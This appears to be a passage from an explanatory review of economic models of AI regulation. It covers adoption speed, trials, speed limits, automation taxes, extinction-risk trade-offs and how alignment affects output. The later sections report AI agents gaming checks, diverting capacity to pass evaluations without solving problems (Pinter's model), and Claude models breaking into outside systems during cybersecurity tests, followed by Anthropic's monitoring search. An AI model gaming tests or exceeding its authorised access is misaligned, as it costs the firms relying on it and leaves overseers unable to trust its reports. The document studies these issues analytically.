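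The model probably understates how much sector rules reduce total output. It adds up the output of all sectors, so holding one sector back doesn't limit the rest.

### When people learn by using AI

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger as time passes, no matter how few use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using the technology. With learning by doing, the more people use AI in the first of the model's two periods, the more likely they are to discover a harm before the second.

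Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and does damage of 4 if it is harmful, and that the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. If nobody could learn anything, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm was below 25 percent. If full use reveals any harm and everyone can then stop, the limit rises to about 39 percent, because the risk taken in the first period pays for better decisions in the second. (The formula in Gans's 2024 manuscript has a sign error and would give 61 percent. The lower figure follows from the payoffs in the model.)

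If nobody can stop, the same numbers call for full adoption only when the chance of harm is below about 15 percent. Between 15 and 28 percent, it is best to start with partial adoption. At 25 percent, for example, society should begin at half scale. Gans summarises how learning changes the best amount of early adoption, compared with a world where nobody learns:

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
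|---|---|---|
| People learn through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| People learn in the lab or with time | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI even without learning more, because the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm.

The type of harm determines which row applies. Gans suggests that testing before release works well for medicines and physical products, which behave in the real world as they do in tests. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but have much broader effects once everyone uses it. Gans's Project Syndicate article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

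### Trials before full release

The developer may also disagree with the regulator about the danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer who is more optimistic than the rest of society and can test a product on a limited number of users before releasing it to everyone. A worried developer would run such a trial even without regulation, but would include too many people because it expects good results and ignores most of the harm to others. It might then release a product that society would rather withdraw.

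Making the developer pay for actual harm doesn't fully solve this. If the regulator expects $100 million of harm and the developer expects $20 million, the developer will plan for a bill of $20 million. A tax charged in advance could work, but the regulator would have to adjust it for the developer's beliefs. Developers who knew this would pretend to be more worried than they were, because more worried developers would pay less tax.

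Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether to allow full release or require a trial of a certain size, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the product. Under this rule, the developer's private beliefs do not matter. An earlier version of the paper, by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), found that requiring approval or requiring tests was not enough.

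The rule is only as good as the regulator's judgment, because the paper defines the best outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the rule will keep useful products off the market, and that will still count as a success in the model.

Companies sometimes limit a release even when no law requires it. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

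### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

People can learn about a technology's dangers both by using it and by waiting, and some dangers may appear only after long use at a large scale. Koh and Sanguanmoo model both kinds of learning. In each period, a developer chooses how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. Scaling up to learn therefore risks locking in a harmful technology, while waiting only delays the gains.

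They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the developer may have scaled up the technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using only its own information. The developer can do anything below the cap without paying a tax. For example, a regulator might let a company run a new kind of AI agent on one million accounts this quarter. The cap might then rise to five million next quarter if nothing serious happened, or stay at one million if something did.

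Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is about the worst case for a regulator that doesn't know what the developer has privately learned or exactly how the developer's interests differ from society's. They prove that no other system of caps, taxes or payments in their model can guarantee society a better outcome than the cap across all these possibilities. The developer might know nothing extra, so the regulator can't be sure of doing better than it would by steering the technology itself. The cap guarantees at least that result, because a developer that goes slower than the cap allows has a reason to hold back. That reason applies even more strongly to society, which gains less from success or suffers more from failure than the developer does.

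The second theorem shows that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only system that gives the worst-case guarantee and that the regulator never has reason to replace. Other systems can give the same guarantee at the outset, but the regulator might later prefer to change them, and a developer who expected that could try to influence the change.

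These results hold only if the developer knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks than society is. A cap cannot speed up a developer who is too cautious, as one might be if competitors would copy most of its gains. The policy with the best worst-case outcome may also do worse on average than a looser one.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also describe a version of the model with safety research, in which a harmful technology may become safe over time, but more slowly at larger scales. Waiting then has a second benefit, and an adaptive speed limit is still the best policy. The theorems don't specify how high the limit should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, and that any such policy may not be needed for some time yet.

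### Giving workers time to move

Even a technology that poses none of these dangers can spread too fast for the people whose work it replaces. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) models workers who can leave an automated job only slowly, because finding another job or learning new skills takes time. While they stay, they can't earn more than it costs to have a machine do the same work, so their wages fall as machines get cheaper. Wages in other jobs rise. In the long run everyone gains, but some workers spend years earning less.

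A temporary tax on the machines raises these workers' wages by making it more expensive to replace them. A small tax costs the economy little, because the machines it discourages firms from using are only slightly cheaper than the workers. The tax should be high at first, when most of the workers are still in their old jobs, and should fall to zero as they leave.

Lehr and Restrepo fitted the model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States, such as data entry, starting in 1985. Each year 2.7 percent of the workers left these jobs, so about half would remain after 26 years. Their incomes fell by 12 percent by 2000 and recovered by 2025. The best policy would have been to tax automation technology at 7.5 to 10 percent for the first decade and then lower the rate. In the version that ended the tax soonest, the rate fell to 1 percent by 2020. The tax would have prevented a welfare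 loss of 1 to 3 percent for these workers, and might have left them up to 1 percent better off than before automation.

Lehr and Restrepo found no overall gain from slowing technological progress itself, even when the government didn't tax automation. Slower progress protects wages, but it makes production less efficient and raises no revenue. With the best tax in place, faster progress always makes society better off. Concern for displaced workers is therefore a reason to slow the use of AI in their occupations, but it doesn't by itself justify limits on developing better models.

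Beraja and Zorzi (2023), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue for a slowdown even if the government doesn't care about inequality. Firms invest in automation now to save money later, but displaced workers need money now and often can't borrow against the better wages they expect. Firms don't take this into account, so they automate too quickly. Slowing down leaves more for people to consume early in the transition, when displaced workers value it most. Beraja and Zorzi describe the best policy as a tax that halves the pace of automation, and they compare the gain to a permanent 4 percent rise in consumption. That is a much larger benefit than in Lehr and Restrepo's example, though the two figures measure different things.

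In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the best policy combines a temporary tax on automation with a more generous safety net. If the government could direct payments to exactly the people whose jobs had changed, it would be better to let automation proceed and compensate them, and there would be no reason for the tax. In practice, it is hard to tell who lost income because of a new technology and who lost it for other reasons. The United States has a programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, but its payments rose by less than one cent for each dollar of labour income lost to trade, according to research that Lehr and Restrepo cite. Broader support, such as unemployment insurance, reaches more people but can also weaken the incentive to work.

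How long the slowdown should last depends on how quickly workers can change sectors. Lehr and Restrepo also studied Colombia, which cut its import tariffs sharply in the early 1990s. They estimate that about 3 percent of affected workers changed sectors each year, and that Colombia should still have had tariffs at a quarter of their original level after ten years. The sudden cut would have made sense only if about 20 percent had changed sectors each year.

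The model assumes that workers eventually reach jobs that the technology hasn't disrupted, which may not be true of AI. If AI spreads to those jobs too, many workers could still have no better jobs to move to after a decade of protection. Long-term income support might then help them more than a temporary tax.

### What would weaken the case for delay

The case for waiting in Acemoglu and Lensman's model depends heavily on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back, *η* would be zero and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one. If only a tenth of sectors would get stuck, instead of half, full adoption of the slower-improving technology should take about 22 years instead of 43. A rule that kept AI easy to replace could therefore reduce the need for delay. For instance, a hospital might have to keep enough trained staff to run without AI.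 Development is harder to reverse than use, since a company can withdraw a service but can't recall a model people have already downloaded.

Delay also looks worse if learning requires wide use. Suppose an AI product seriously harms one user in 100,000. A trial with 10,000 users has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing at least one case, and raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 300,000 users. A gradual release would probably reveal the harm before most people were exposed, while a pause would not reveal it at all. This argument applies only to harms that society can observe and recover from, which excludes irreversible catastrophes.

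A regulator who knows less than the firm can still use a speed limit, but this can delay the benefits of a safe product. A developer with private evidence of safety can't go faster until it convinces the regulator. Sector rules require the regulator to know which sectors are dangerous, and it may not. If it misjudges them, it could hold back the safe sectors and leave the dangerous ones unrestricted. A single tax on all sectors avoids that mistake, but it can't improve the order in which they adopt AI.

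The models of harm also cover only a single economy or developer, so they leave out leakage, in which restricted activity moves elsewhere. If companies release their products abroad first because of a national speed limit, the country with the limit loses some early gains and may still suffer cyberattacks or disinformation from outside. It could also learn from other countries' experience, which would make waiting more informative than it is in Gans's model.

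## Models that weigh growth against the risk of catastrophe

Acemoglu and Lensman model a disaster as lost output, and society learns from it and carries on. Human extinction would leave nobody to learn or recover. Economists who study that risk compare the value of extra income with the value of the years of life everyone could lose.

### When to switch the AI off

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagined an AI that makes the economy grow very fast but might kill everyone, and asked how long society should run it. In the simplest version, each year of use raises consumption by a proportion *g* and carries a chance *δ* of extinction. Growth ends when society switches the AI off, and people keep the consumption they have reached. Another year is worthwhile as long as the extra growth is worth more than the expected loss of life, so the best time to stop is when

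*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life at consumption *c*, as a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, because extra spending adds less to their wellbeing and they have more to lose by dying.

In Jones's main case, the AI brings 10 percent growth a year and a 1 percent annual chance of extinction. Society should then run the AI until *v*, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, reaches 10. How long that takes depends on *γ*, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and *v* rises with the natural logarithm of consumption. Raising *v* from 6 to 10 then requires a 55-fold rise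 in consumption (*e*<sup>4</sup> is about 55), which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those 40 years is about 67 percent, so society would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

If *γ* is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, however much consumption grows. With today's consumption set at 1, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when *c* is only 1.57. The table gives Jones's results, plus a row for *γ* = 1.5 calculated from the same formula.

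| *γ* | Consumption when society stops | Years of AI use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 times | 8.1 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

With 10 percent growth and an annual risk of 2 percent, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is already below today's *v*. Society should then never switch the AI on, for any *γ* in the table. At that growth rate, *g*/*δ* is below today's *v* whenever the risk is more than about 1.7 percent a year.

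Better alignment would lower *δ* and so lengthen the period of fast growth. If *γ* is 2, halving the annual risk to 0.5 percent extends the optimal period of AI use from 4.5 to 11 years. People become richer, but the total risk of extinction rises slightly, from 4.4 to 5.3 percent, because society uses the safer AI for much longer.

Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

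### What longer lives change

AI might also help people live longer. In a second model, Jones gave society a choice between never adopting AI and adopting it permanently, with a one-time risk of extinction at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk at which adoption would still be worthwhile.

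| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little extra risk, because wellbeing soon approaches its ceiling as consumption rises. A lower death rate justifies far more risk, because it adds years of life, which are also what people lose in an extinction. Jones's example assumes a large drop in the death rate, equivalent to raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

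Longer lives are a reason to accept the danger only if achieving them requires the dangerous AI. If specialised medical software could halve the death rate without posing the same risk, the acceptable risk from a more powerful system would fall back towards the figures for consumption alone.

### How much to spend on lowering the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that AI arrives whatever society does and considers how much to spend on making it safer. Jones starts from Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of Americans and led them to give up nearly 4 percent of GDP through reduced activity. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

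The best share of GDP to spend, *s*, satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

where *η* is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, *δ* is the risk of extinction, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, about 180 times yearly consumption. With *η* at 0.01 and *δ* at 1 percent, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

Jones's full model gives a much higher figure, 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. It assumes a 1 percent risk over the decade, of which spending could remove at most half. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. These assumptions make safety spending far more effective than in the rough calculation, with *η* at about 0.28. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for the decade would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

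When one assumption is changed at a time, the best amount to spend ranges from 5.9 percent of GDP, if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5 percent, if people also cared about one future generation. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. It was zero in 33 percent of them, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

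The least certain input is how much a dollar of safety research lowers the chance of extinction, because nobody has measured it. The model also assumes that the spending wouldn't take researchers or chips away from AI development, though at that scale it probably would.

### State hazard and step hazard

In both of Jones's papers, AI is the source of the danger. But the world already has nuclear weapons and could face engineered pandemics, and a pause in AI wouldn't remove either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a distinction between state hazards and step hazards in his book *Superintelligence*, as Damon Binder (2021) notes in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*. A state hazard grows with the time spent at a level of technology, as the risk of nuclear war does. A step hazard comes with each advance to a higher level. For example, the first use of an AI that nobody can control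 would be equally dangerous in 2030 or 2040, unless people learned something useful in between. Gan's model, covered in a later section, includes both hazards.

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster growth can lower the total risk from state hazards. They call the yearly chance of catastrophe at technology level *A* the hazard rate, *δ*(*A*). Total risk over all time is then

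*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*)/*Ȧ* *dA*

where *Ȧ* is the speed at which technology advances when it is at level *A*. The chance of surviving is *e*<sup>−*X*</sup>. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each dangerous level, and so halves its contribution to *X*.

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.2 percent a year for a century, after which technology makes the world safe. Then *X* is 0.2 and the chance of survival is 82 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 50 years and the chance of survival rises to 90 percent. If technology stops advancing during the dangerous period, *X* keeps growing and catastrophe is eventually certain.

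This argument doesn't establish that a safe level exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's other argument gives a reason to expect one, which is that richer societies will pay more for safety. In their model, a planner can give up some consumption to lower the hazard rate. While people are poor, they value extra consumption more than safety, so the hazard rate rises as technology advances. Once they are rich, they give up a growing share of possible consumption and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this inverted U an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that economists use for pollution. If *γ* is above 1, the hazard rate falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of lasting survival.

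They simulated this with *γ* at 1.5 and a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year today. The hazard rate starts to fall in about 25 years, and the overall chance of survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

In this simulation, freezing technology for a year without doing useful safety work would add only about 0.1 percentage points to total risk. If AI posed a step hazard of 5 percent, a year's pause would therefore make humanity safer as long as it let researchers lower that hazard to below about 4.9 percent.

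### When faster growth adds to the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result applies when all technology speeds up together. If only dangerous technologies speed up and protective ones don't, total risk can rise. In one of their examples, this imbalance makes long-term survival impossible. A limit on frontier AI is also unbalanced, since it slows vaccines and other protective work only if they depend on the restricted models. Trammell and Aschenbrenner support measures to reduce risk if they are well targeted and slow general progress only a little. Limits on AI would be harder to justify by that standard if AI drove most growth, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

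For step hazards, going faster adds to total risk if danger rises more than in proportion to speed, as when running two risky experiments at once is more than twice as dangerous as running one. If running two is exactly twice as dangerous, speed doesn't affect total risk, and society can lower that risk only by stopping earlier. Trammell and Aschenbrenner place Jones's AI model in this proportional case.

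Good safety policy makes speed less dangerous in their model, partly because one measure can protect against several experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works like this, but safety equipment that every laboratory must buy does not. If all the danger comes from step hazards, a complete stop is the safest choice.

The benefits of wealth also depend on governments using it well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite research by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that policy on existential risk is far from optimal even by conventional cost-benefit standards. If governments don't use wealth to improve safety, faster growth may not reduce the danger as the model predicts.

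In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually positive and may be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article for business readers, treats the paper as a general case against slowing down: "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But the article also quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's concession that the safest growth rate can be finite, so growth can be too fast.

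### How long to wait for safety research

Jones's model of when to switch off the AI does not include the option of pausing first to make it safer. Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs*, added that option, along with 2 percent annual growth when the AI is off. That growth alone weakens the case for taking risks. In one case with *γ* close to 1, the best length of time to use the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

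Houlden then tested a six-month pause that lowered the annual risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. Its effect on the value of the future ranged from a gain of 3.3 percent to a loss of around 0.4 percent, depending mainly on *γ* and the discount rate.

When Houlden let society choose how long to pause, the original results showed no pause in many cases. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code had stopped at local optima and missed better solutions. With the corrected code, pauses were worthwhile for more values of *γ*.

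For example, suppose AI would bring 30 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk, and each year of pausing lowers that risk by about 10 percent. With *γ* at 2 and a discount rate of 4 percent, the best pause in Houlden's set-up lasts roughly five and a half years. That pause raises welfare by only about 0.2 percent compared with no pause, so a somewhat shorter or longer one would do nearly as well. Houlden cautions that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people invest in safety research at the same time.

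Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses a different measure, the expected remaining life of people alive today. He assumes that without superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing, they might have 1,400. Launching it with a probability *x* of killing everyone would lengthen expected life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life, the limit would be 33 percent.

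That calculation compares launching now with never launching. If safety improves over time, waiting makes sense until another year of research saves fewer expected lives than the delay costs in ordinary deaths. At a life expectancy of 40 years, about 2.5 percent of people die each year. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, an online forum, gives these waiting times:

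| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

If the risk falls 10 percent a year, it is still about 19 percent at the best launch date. Discounting future years of life at 3 percent lengthens the wait from 8 months to 2.6 years for a 20 percent initial risk, and from 9.4 to 11.3 years for a 50 percent risk.

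Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system. For many of the inputs he tried, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He also models safety tests, which allow an earlier launch when a system passes and a later one when it fails. The best launch date differs between people, because those who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than those who are young and comfortable.

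In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom acknowledges that the paper leaves out important considerations, including future generations. The paper therefore supports moving quickly only for someone who gives those generations little weight and expects AI to extend life by centuries.

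### Uncertain risks, discount rates and competition

All these models rely on estimates that nobody can check against past cases. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Jones's second model calculates the highest acceptable risk instead of assuming a level of risk, and readers can compare the result with their own estimate. This helps only a little, because the acceptable risk for 10 percent growth ranges from 1.9 to 57 percent. The survey's medians are therefore too high under some of Jones's assumptions and acceptable under others.

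The discount rate also changes the results, and the direction can depend on whether AI extends lives. With infinite consumption and *γ* at 2, Jones lowered the discount rate, after subtracting the birth rate, from 1 percent to −0.45 percent. If AI didn't extend lives, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose from 30 to 91 percent, because the extra years of life also became more valuable.

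Trammell and Aschenbrenner's findings about state hazards depend less on discounting, because they hold for a planner with any discount rate the model allows, as long as *γ* is above 1. But they are about the chance of survival, so they can't establish how much consumption people should give up to improve it.

In these models, a single planner makes every decision, but in reality companies and countries compete. One participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of an early version of the growth argument, objected that fear of being conquered can lead countries to develop dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. Binder adds that selfish actors who value their own survival would rationally take larger risks than are best for humanity. Sharing safety techniques with them may not always lower the total risk, since they could decide to launch sooner if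 their system were safer.

Policymakers can still use the planner's choice as a target. In a 2025 paper, Jones recognises that AI companies' actions have "huge externalities" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. But the target is less useful to a country acting alone, because its rivals may continue developing AI.

### Should growth be the goal?

Economists who weigh growth against catastrophe usually assume that more consumption is good, even if each increase is worth less than the last. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, reject growth as a goal for wealthy countries. Their school, post-growth economics, holds that extra income does little for wellbeing once people have met their needs, and that producing it damages the environment. They argue that technical work on alignment will not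 be enough, because companies competing for profit and market share have reasons to put speed before safety.

They want AI policy to aim at meeting everyone's basic needs within environmental limits. Their proposals include capping data centres' energy use and computing, and turning the main AI laboratories into collectively owned not-for-profits. They also prefer specialised tools under human control to agents that act on their own. These measures would slow frontier development and the replacement of workers, but could leave room for AI in medicine and science.

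O'Neill and colleagues' view of income resembles Jones's results with a *γ* of 2 or 3, where extra consumption soon stops justifying much risk. But Jones points out that poor people gain more from growth and might accept more risk to get it. This is a bigger problem for worldwide limits on AI than for O'Neill and colleagues' case against growth in rich countries.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work suggests a stronger reply: an economy that stopped advancing would still face nuclear weapons and other ongoing hazards, with less new wealth to spend on reducing them. O'Neill and colleagues would answer that societies can redirect existing resources and that less competition would reduce danger. They base this argument on principles and related research, without a model that estimates how much the risk would fall.

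Their most doubtful claim is that AI developed in a growth-oriented economy would learn to pursue growth itself, perhaps at humanity's expense. A company can seek growth without training its models to do so. The argument about competition doesn't depend on that claim, because a company in a hurry may release an unsafe model whatever goals the model has.

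## How alignment affects output: models and measurements

The models of catastrophe assume that society gives up some growth for safety. Alignment can also raise or lower output in years without a catastrophe by changing how much useful work AI does. Safety work uses chips that could otherwise go toward stronger models, and it sometimes removes abilities that customers would have used. But it can also make agents more reliable, so they can do more work with less checking.

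### When it pays to delegate

Suppose a firm can pay a person $100 to do a task or an agent $5, but each failure by the agent costs $1,000. At an 8 percent failure rate, the agent's expected cost is 5 + 0.08 × 1,000, or $85, so the firm should use the agent. At 10 percent, the expected cost is $105, so it should use the person. The break-even rate is 9.5 percent. Reducing the failure rate from 10 to 8 percent therefore moves the task from the person to the agent, but a larger reduction from 20 to 12 percent does not, because the rate stays above break-even.

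The firm can also check the agent's work. Suppose each check costs $30 and catches every failure, and a person redoes each failed task for $100.

| Failure rate | Agent without checks | Agent with checks | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $15 | $36 | Agent without checks |
| 3% | $35 | $38 | Agent without checks |
| 8% | $85 | $43 | Agent with checks |
| 10% | $105 | $45 | Agent with checks |
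| 50% | $505 | $85 | Agent with checks |
| 70% | $705 | $105 | Person |

If the firm checks the agent's work, delegation is worthwhile at failure rates of up to 65 percent, so even an unreliable agent is useful if its mistakes are easy to find. When the failure rate is below about 3.3 percent, the firm saves money by dropping the checks.

Misalignment can do more damage than ordinary error, because an agent that games a check makes its failures look like successes. If the check catches only half the failures, the cost at a 10 percent failure rate doubles from $45 to $90. Delegation then loses money once the failure rate passes about 12 percent, instead of 65 percent.

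### The cost of checking

Checking AI's work may become the main limit on how much AI adds to output. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation falls quickly as compute and recorded knowledge grow. Verification costs fall much more slowly because they depend on human time and on how long mistakes take to show. Agents can then do more and more work that is too expensive to check. This could explain why the first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds.

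The danger is greatest for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Firms may use AI for them anyway, because they keep the savings and other people bear part of the harm. In the delegation example, suppose outsiders bear $700 of each $1,000 failure. At a 10 percent failure rate, the firm pays $35 a task without checks and $45 with them, so it skips the checks. This raises the total cost to society from $45 to $105 a task. If the firm had to pay for the whole failure, it would still delegate the task but check the work. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules of this kind, along with public investment in verification.

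They also expect automation to reduce the number of people who can check AI's work. Junior staff become experts partly by doing routine work, and they lose that training when agents do it. Firms could use AI to check AI, but the two systems may miss the same errors.

The argument depends on verification staying expensive, but alignment progress could make it cheaper. A firm with good evidence that an agent doesn't hide its failures could check a sample of the work instead of all of it.

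### Whether prices can discipline agents

Misaligned agents waste resources that firms pay for, so competition might limit the problem without any rule. Gabor Pinter, of the Bank for International Settlements, studied this in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (November 2026). It is a general-equilibrium model, meaning that wages and prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market. Each firm owns an amount of AI capacity, *A*, and lets an agent decide how to use it. The agent diverts an amount *b* to an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the underlying problem. It chooses *b* to maximise

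*m* × profit(*A* − *b*) + *ψ* × log(1 + *b*/*b*<sub>0</sub>)

The first term is the profit from useful work, multiplied by *m*, the share that firms expect to keep after a possible economy-wide loss. The second is the agent's score on the unauthorised task. The weight *ψ* measures how much the agent values that score, and *b*<sub>0</sub> determines how quickly extra diversion stops adding to it.

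When agents divert capacity, firms have less useful AI for their employees to work with, so they want fewer employees and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable. Because agents also value profit, they divert less than they would if wages stayed the same.

Shared risk weakens this restraint. Diversion raises the chance of an economy-wide loss, for example when an agent's unauthorised actions damage systems that many firms use. Such a loss reduces profits but leaves the agent's score unchanged. As such losses become more likely, useful work becomes less attractive to the agent, so it diverts more.

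If this feedback is strong enough, the same economy can settle at a low or a high level of diversion. In Pinter's illustration, agents with the same objectives divert about 3 percent of capacity in the good outcome and 87 percent in the bad one. By the model's formulas, the chance of the common loss is about 14 percent in the good outcome and 99 percent in the bad one, and output before the loss is about a third lower in the bad outcome. Each outcome sustains itself. If agents expect others to divert a lot, they expect profits to be lost, which makes diversion more attractive to them too. The illustration assumes a loss that destroys 99 percent of output, so it shows that such outcomes are possible but does not forecast them.

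In the basic one-sector model, firms buy too much AI. Each firm treats wages and the shared risk as fixed, but when all firms expand, wages rise, agents divert more capacity, and the common loss becomes more likely. In one example, firms install one unit of capacity when 0.86 units would be best for people. The overbuying result requires that agents divert some capacity and that the feedback from shared risk is too weak to make diversion self-reinforcing.

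With two sectors, the market can instead invest too little in one of them. Suppose a final product needs both software and devices. If device makers add AI capacity, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which draws the software agent back to useful work. In Pinter's example, the software agent diverts 61 percent of its capacity and the device agent only 0.25 percent. A small addition to device capacity lowers total diversion by about 2 percent of the amount added, while a small addition to software capacity raises it by about 63 percent of the amount added.

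A small charge on software's AI capacity therefore raises welfare, while a charge on device makers' AI capacity lowers it. The same charge on both raises welfare overall because the gain from software is larger. When Pinter varied how strongly the agents valued their scores, expanding the device sector raised welfare in 25 of 27 cases. But if buyers can easily replace one good with the other (with these numbers, an elasticity of substitution of 3.5 or more), the device sector is no longer an exception, and cutting AI capacity helps in any sector where agents divert some of it.

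More checking doesn't always help either. Firms in the model can pay for verification that lowers *ψ*, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for faulty code. If every firm does this, agents do more useful work, firms compete for employees and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI less profitable, so some of the diversion returns and each firm gains less from its checks than it expected. Without shared risk, firms would buy slightly too much verification. With shared risk, verification has the further benefit of making the common loss less likely, so firms may buy too much or too little. Moving a little money from AI capacity to verification does make people better off, because diversion falls while useful output stays about the same.

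Wider automation can also reduce diversion. In another example, labour's share of income falls from 65 to 55 percent as AI takes over more tasks, with no change in AI capacity. Useful work then pays better, and diversion falls from 11.4 to 6.6 percent of capacity. Output rises by 5 percent, but wages fall by 11 percent.

To gauge the likely magnitudes, Pinter had Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models each give three assessments of 10,000 hypothetical software firms over one year. Their central answers imply a single outcome in which agents divert 1 to 7 percent of capacity and the common loss has a 0.1 to 1.3 percent chance of happening. Shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. If a 1 percent cut in useful AI lowers output by 0.1 percent, as Pinter assumes, diverting 6.6 percent of capacity would directly lower output by only about 0.7 percent.

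These numbers are guesses by language models, the kind of system being modeled. Pinter points out that low diversion was largely an input. Two of the 36 scenarios the language models supplied imply a common loss with a probability of about 68 or 83 percent.

Wages also restrain an agent only if it values profit and responds to changes in it, which may not be true of a coding agent that is only trying to pass a test. The model assumes that firms can't produce anything without AI, so it leaves out firms that don't adopt AI because they distrust it. Misalignment could reduce output more through this distrust than through diverted capacity.

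### What safety costs in compute and ability

Some safety work uses large amounts of AI without producing anything to sell. After Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. Safety productivity, meaning how much work like this lowers the risk, is an important input to the model in the next section.

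Safety work can also reduce a model's abilities. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model was still much better at hacking than the previous one.

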